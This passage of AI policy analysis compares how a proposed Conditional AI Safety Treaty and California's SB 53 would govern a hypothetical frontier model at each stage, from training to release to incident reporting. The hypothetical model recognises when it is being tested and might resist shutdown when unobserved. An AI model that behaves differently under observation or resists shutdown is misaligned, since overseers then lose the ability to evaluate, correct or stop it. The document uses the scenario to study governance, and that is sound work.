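
### One model under two sets of rules

Suppose a company with annual revenue of $2 billion plans a model that will take 3 × 10²⁶ operations to train. In tests, the model is no help to anyone trying to make a biological weapon. But it often detects when it is being tested, and nobody can tell whether it would resist shutdown if it detected no observers. The table shows how the Conditional AI Safety Treaty, read strictly so that the developer bears the burden, and SB 53 would each apply to this model.

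| Stage | Conditional AI Safety Treaty | California SB 53 |
|---|---|---|
| Before training | The company's computing provider reports its use of chips, and auditors check its security and management | The company publishes its framework and needs no permission |
| During training | Institutes test the model at intervals they have approved | The company follows its framework |
| Tests are inconclusive | The institutes are not convinced, so development stops | The company decides what to do |
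| Use inside the company | Stops, if the pause covers it | Continues; the company sends the state a summary of its risk assessments every three months |
| Release | Only after new evidence convinces the institutes | On the company's chosen date, with a published summary of the results |
| After a serious incident | Institutes can reopen the question | The company reports within 15 days, or 24 hours if lives are in imminent danger |

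Both sets of rules allow the model's release if tests clearly show that it is safe. They differ most when the evidence is unfavorable. If tests had shown that the model resisted shutdown, the treaty would require a pause, while SB 53 would require the company to publish a summary of that finding and follow its own framework. The company could not lawfully lie about the result. Bad publicity, an employee's warning or the threat of a later lawsuit might persuade the company not to release the model, but SB 53 would not let the state stop the release.

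The main risk under SB 53 is therefore that a company releases a dangerous model, while the main risk under the treaty is that it can't release a safe one. If the hypothetical model were harmless, the treaty would keep it from users until researchers developed a better test. The company could shorten the wait by making a control argument instead.

SB 53 would be little affected if a rival country took no part. Crowell & Moring's *Illinois Imposes Transparency and Safety Obligations on Frontier AI Systems* notes that the state laws apply to any developer whose models are accessible to users in the state, wherever the company is based. A foreign developer could avoid the laws by staying out of those markets, but it would gain little advantage over American companies, because publishing a framework hardly slows a developer down.

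The treaty would be seriously weakened, because the company's model would be on hold while the rival trained a similar one with no outside tests. This is the usual problem with one-sided restraint in a race. Scholefield and colleagues recognise this and say the treaty would have to include both the United States and China to be effective.

They suggest that members could bring other countries into the treaty by sharing the benefits of AI and restricting trade in AI products with non-members. To check compliance, inspectors could track chip shipments, look for data centres with satellites and infrared cameras, and visit suspicious sites. These measures would work best against a country that needs imported chips or foreign customers, and much less well against one that makes its own chips and wants AGI for military reasons.

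Governments could also write the treaty so that it binds nobody until enough countries have joined. The Montreal Protocol came into force only once countries responsible for two-thirds of the world's use of the controlled chemicals had ratified it. A similar clause for AI could require ratification by every country able to train a model above the threshold. No member would then have to pause alone, but one country's refusal could block the treaty indefinitely. Until the treaty took effect, the hypothetical model would be subject only to laws like California's.
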